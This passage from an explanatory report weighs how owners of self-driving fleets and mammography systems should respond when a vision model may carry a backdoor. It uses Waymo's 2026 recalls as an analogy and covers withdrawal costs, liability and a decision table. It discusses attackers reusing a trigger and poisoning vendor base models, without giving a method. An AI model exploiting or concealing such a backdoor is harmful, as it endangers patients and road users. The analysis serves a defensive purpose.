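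Correlated failure is hard to detect in one network's figures. If a network's radiologists would miss 16 cancers a year anyway, about six more could be mistaken for chance variation. If 100 networks of that size used the same model, there would be 570 extra missed cancers on top of about 1,600. That increase would be hard to overlook, but only if somebody combined the networks' records.

### How Waymo handled shared faults in 2026

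Waymo's 2026 recalls, though unrelated to backdoors, show what happens when thousands of cars share one fault and how a repair can fall short.

In April, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks on Phoenix freeways six times, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers 3,871 cars and lists the defect rate as 100%. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

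Waymo sent out new software between 16 and 29 June. According to the filing, Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, but *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) dates the gradual return to late July.

The repair did not prevent further closed-lane incidents. Eight more occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three followed on 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None caused a collision or an injury. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year, but continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

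Two more recalls followed, each apparently covering the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One was for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed before filing the notice. The closed-lane fault still had no remedy at the end of November, so the cars stayed off freeways.

Waymo had previously used a restriction in place of a repair. After cars slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April, while the final remedy was still in development, according to NHTSA. In an earlier fault, closer to a missed stop sign, cars that had stopped for a school bus moved off again before the bus had retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). All the affected cars had already received new software.

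A carmaker whose vision model had a backdoor would find most of this harder. Roadworks are common, so Waymo learned within months that its first fix had not been enough, but a failed backdoor repair could go unnoticed until the attacker used the trigger again. Waymo also owns every affected car and updated them all in two weeks. A manufacturer that sells to the public has to reach the owners first, and some cars may go without the repair for a long time.

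### What withdrawal costs

Suspending Waymo's whole service for a week would lead to about 12 extra injury crashes, if people drove the same miles themselves. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. That is 82% lower, or 841 fewer crashes over the total distance. The weekly estimate multiplies the difference of 3.1 crashes per million miles by 4 million miles, since Waymo (2026) reported in March that it was driving over 4 million miles a week.

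Unless a backdoor caused more than about 12 injury crashes a week, suspending the fleet would injure more people on average than leaving it running. This argument for leaving it running has some force, but it relies on an average crash rate that an attacker can change. Once attackers know that a trigger works, they can use it more often and in more dangerous places, so last week's crash count does little to predict next week's.

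The benefit is also uncertain. Without Waymo, some passengers would take a bus or stay at home instead of driving. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, says Waymo's software keeps changing, so data from old miles may not reflect how the current cars perform. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller reduction of 68%, from 4.06 to 1.28 crashes per million miles. Waymo and the institute differ most on San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the institute found a crash rate only 35% lower. They may have counted different kinds of crash.

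Partial withdrawal usually loses much less of the benefit than full withdrawal. During the freeway pause, Waymo continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it can't show whether the pause increased or reduced injuries. These figures also don't apply to a sign reader that assists a human driver. Switching off the reader loses only what it added to the driver's own attention.

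### Who bears the harm and who pays

The people most at risk often have no say in the decision. A pedestrian did not choose the car's software, and a patient rarely knows which model read the scan. The attacker ought to be held responsible, but may be impossible to find. Abtahi considers tracing the source impossible when someone has poisoned a vendor's base model, and very difficult when many hospitals have trained a model together.

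Several firms may also have handled the data. Chen and colleagues note that the makers of two well-known driving datasets, nuScenes and PandaSet, credit an outside company with the labelling, and that another dataset relied on an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They cite these as ordinary practice and do not suggest that anyone tampered with the labels.

An injured person would usually claim against the manufacturer, the operator or the hospital. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes cybersecurity part of the test for a defect. Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party, such as an attacker, contributed to the damage. In the United States, such claims mostly fall under state law, and the outcome is harder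 to predict. In any jurisdiction, an owner who knew about a backdoor and changed nothing would be in a weak position, and the reporting duties described earlier create a record of when the owner knew.

Liability can push an owner towards the wrong choice, because it covers only harm that somebody can trace. In the smaller mammography attack, suspending the model with a two-week wait causes about four deaths, while leaving it on causes 0.6. A hospital that worries mainly about lawsuits would still switch the model off, because a family has an obvious claim if a relative died after the backdoored model hid a tumour, but will probably never connect a death to a two-week delay. Lost revenue pushes a taxi company towards leaving its model on, and there is no reason to expect the two pressures to balance at the point of least harm.

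The table gives the action that seems best in common situations, assuming the owner can carry it out without long delays elsewhere.

| Situation | Best action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A test has flagged the model, but nobody has made a trigger work | Keep it in use with extra checks and test further | Many flagged models may be clean |
| A trigger works, and another safeguard catches the error everywhere the model is used | Keep it in restricted use and prepare a repair or replacement | u is low even where the attacker chooses the place |
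| A trigger works, and the safeguard covers only some roads or patients | Withdraw the function where there is no cover | The attacker can aim for the gaps |
| A trigger works, and the model acts alone where an error could kill | Suspend it until a replacement is ready | The owner cannot show that a repair has worked |
| Suspension would delay urgent care, and staff can read every scan | Keep it on, with staff recording their own finding first | Waiting may do more harm than the backdoor |
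| A repair removes the trigger but damages an important class | Try another repair, or add a separate check for that class | The damage occurs every day, and the attack may not |
| Investigators have found the source, and a model without that source is available | Replace the model | A new model is less likely to have a working backdoor |
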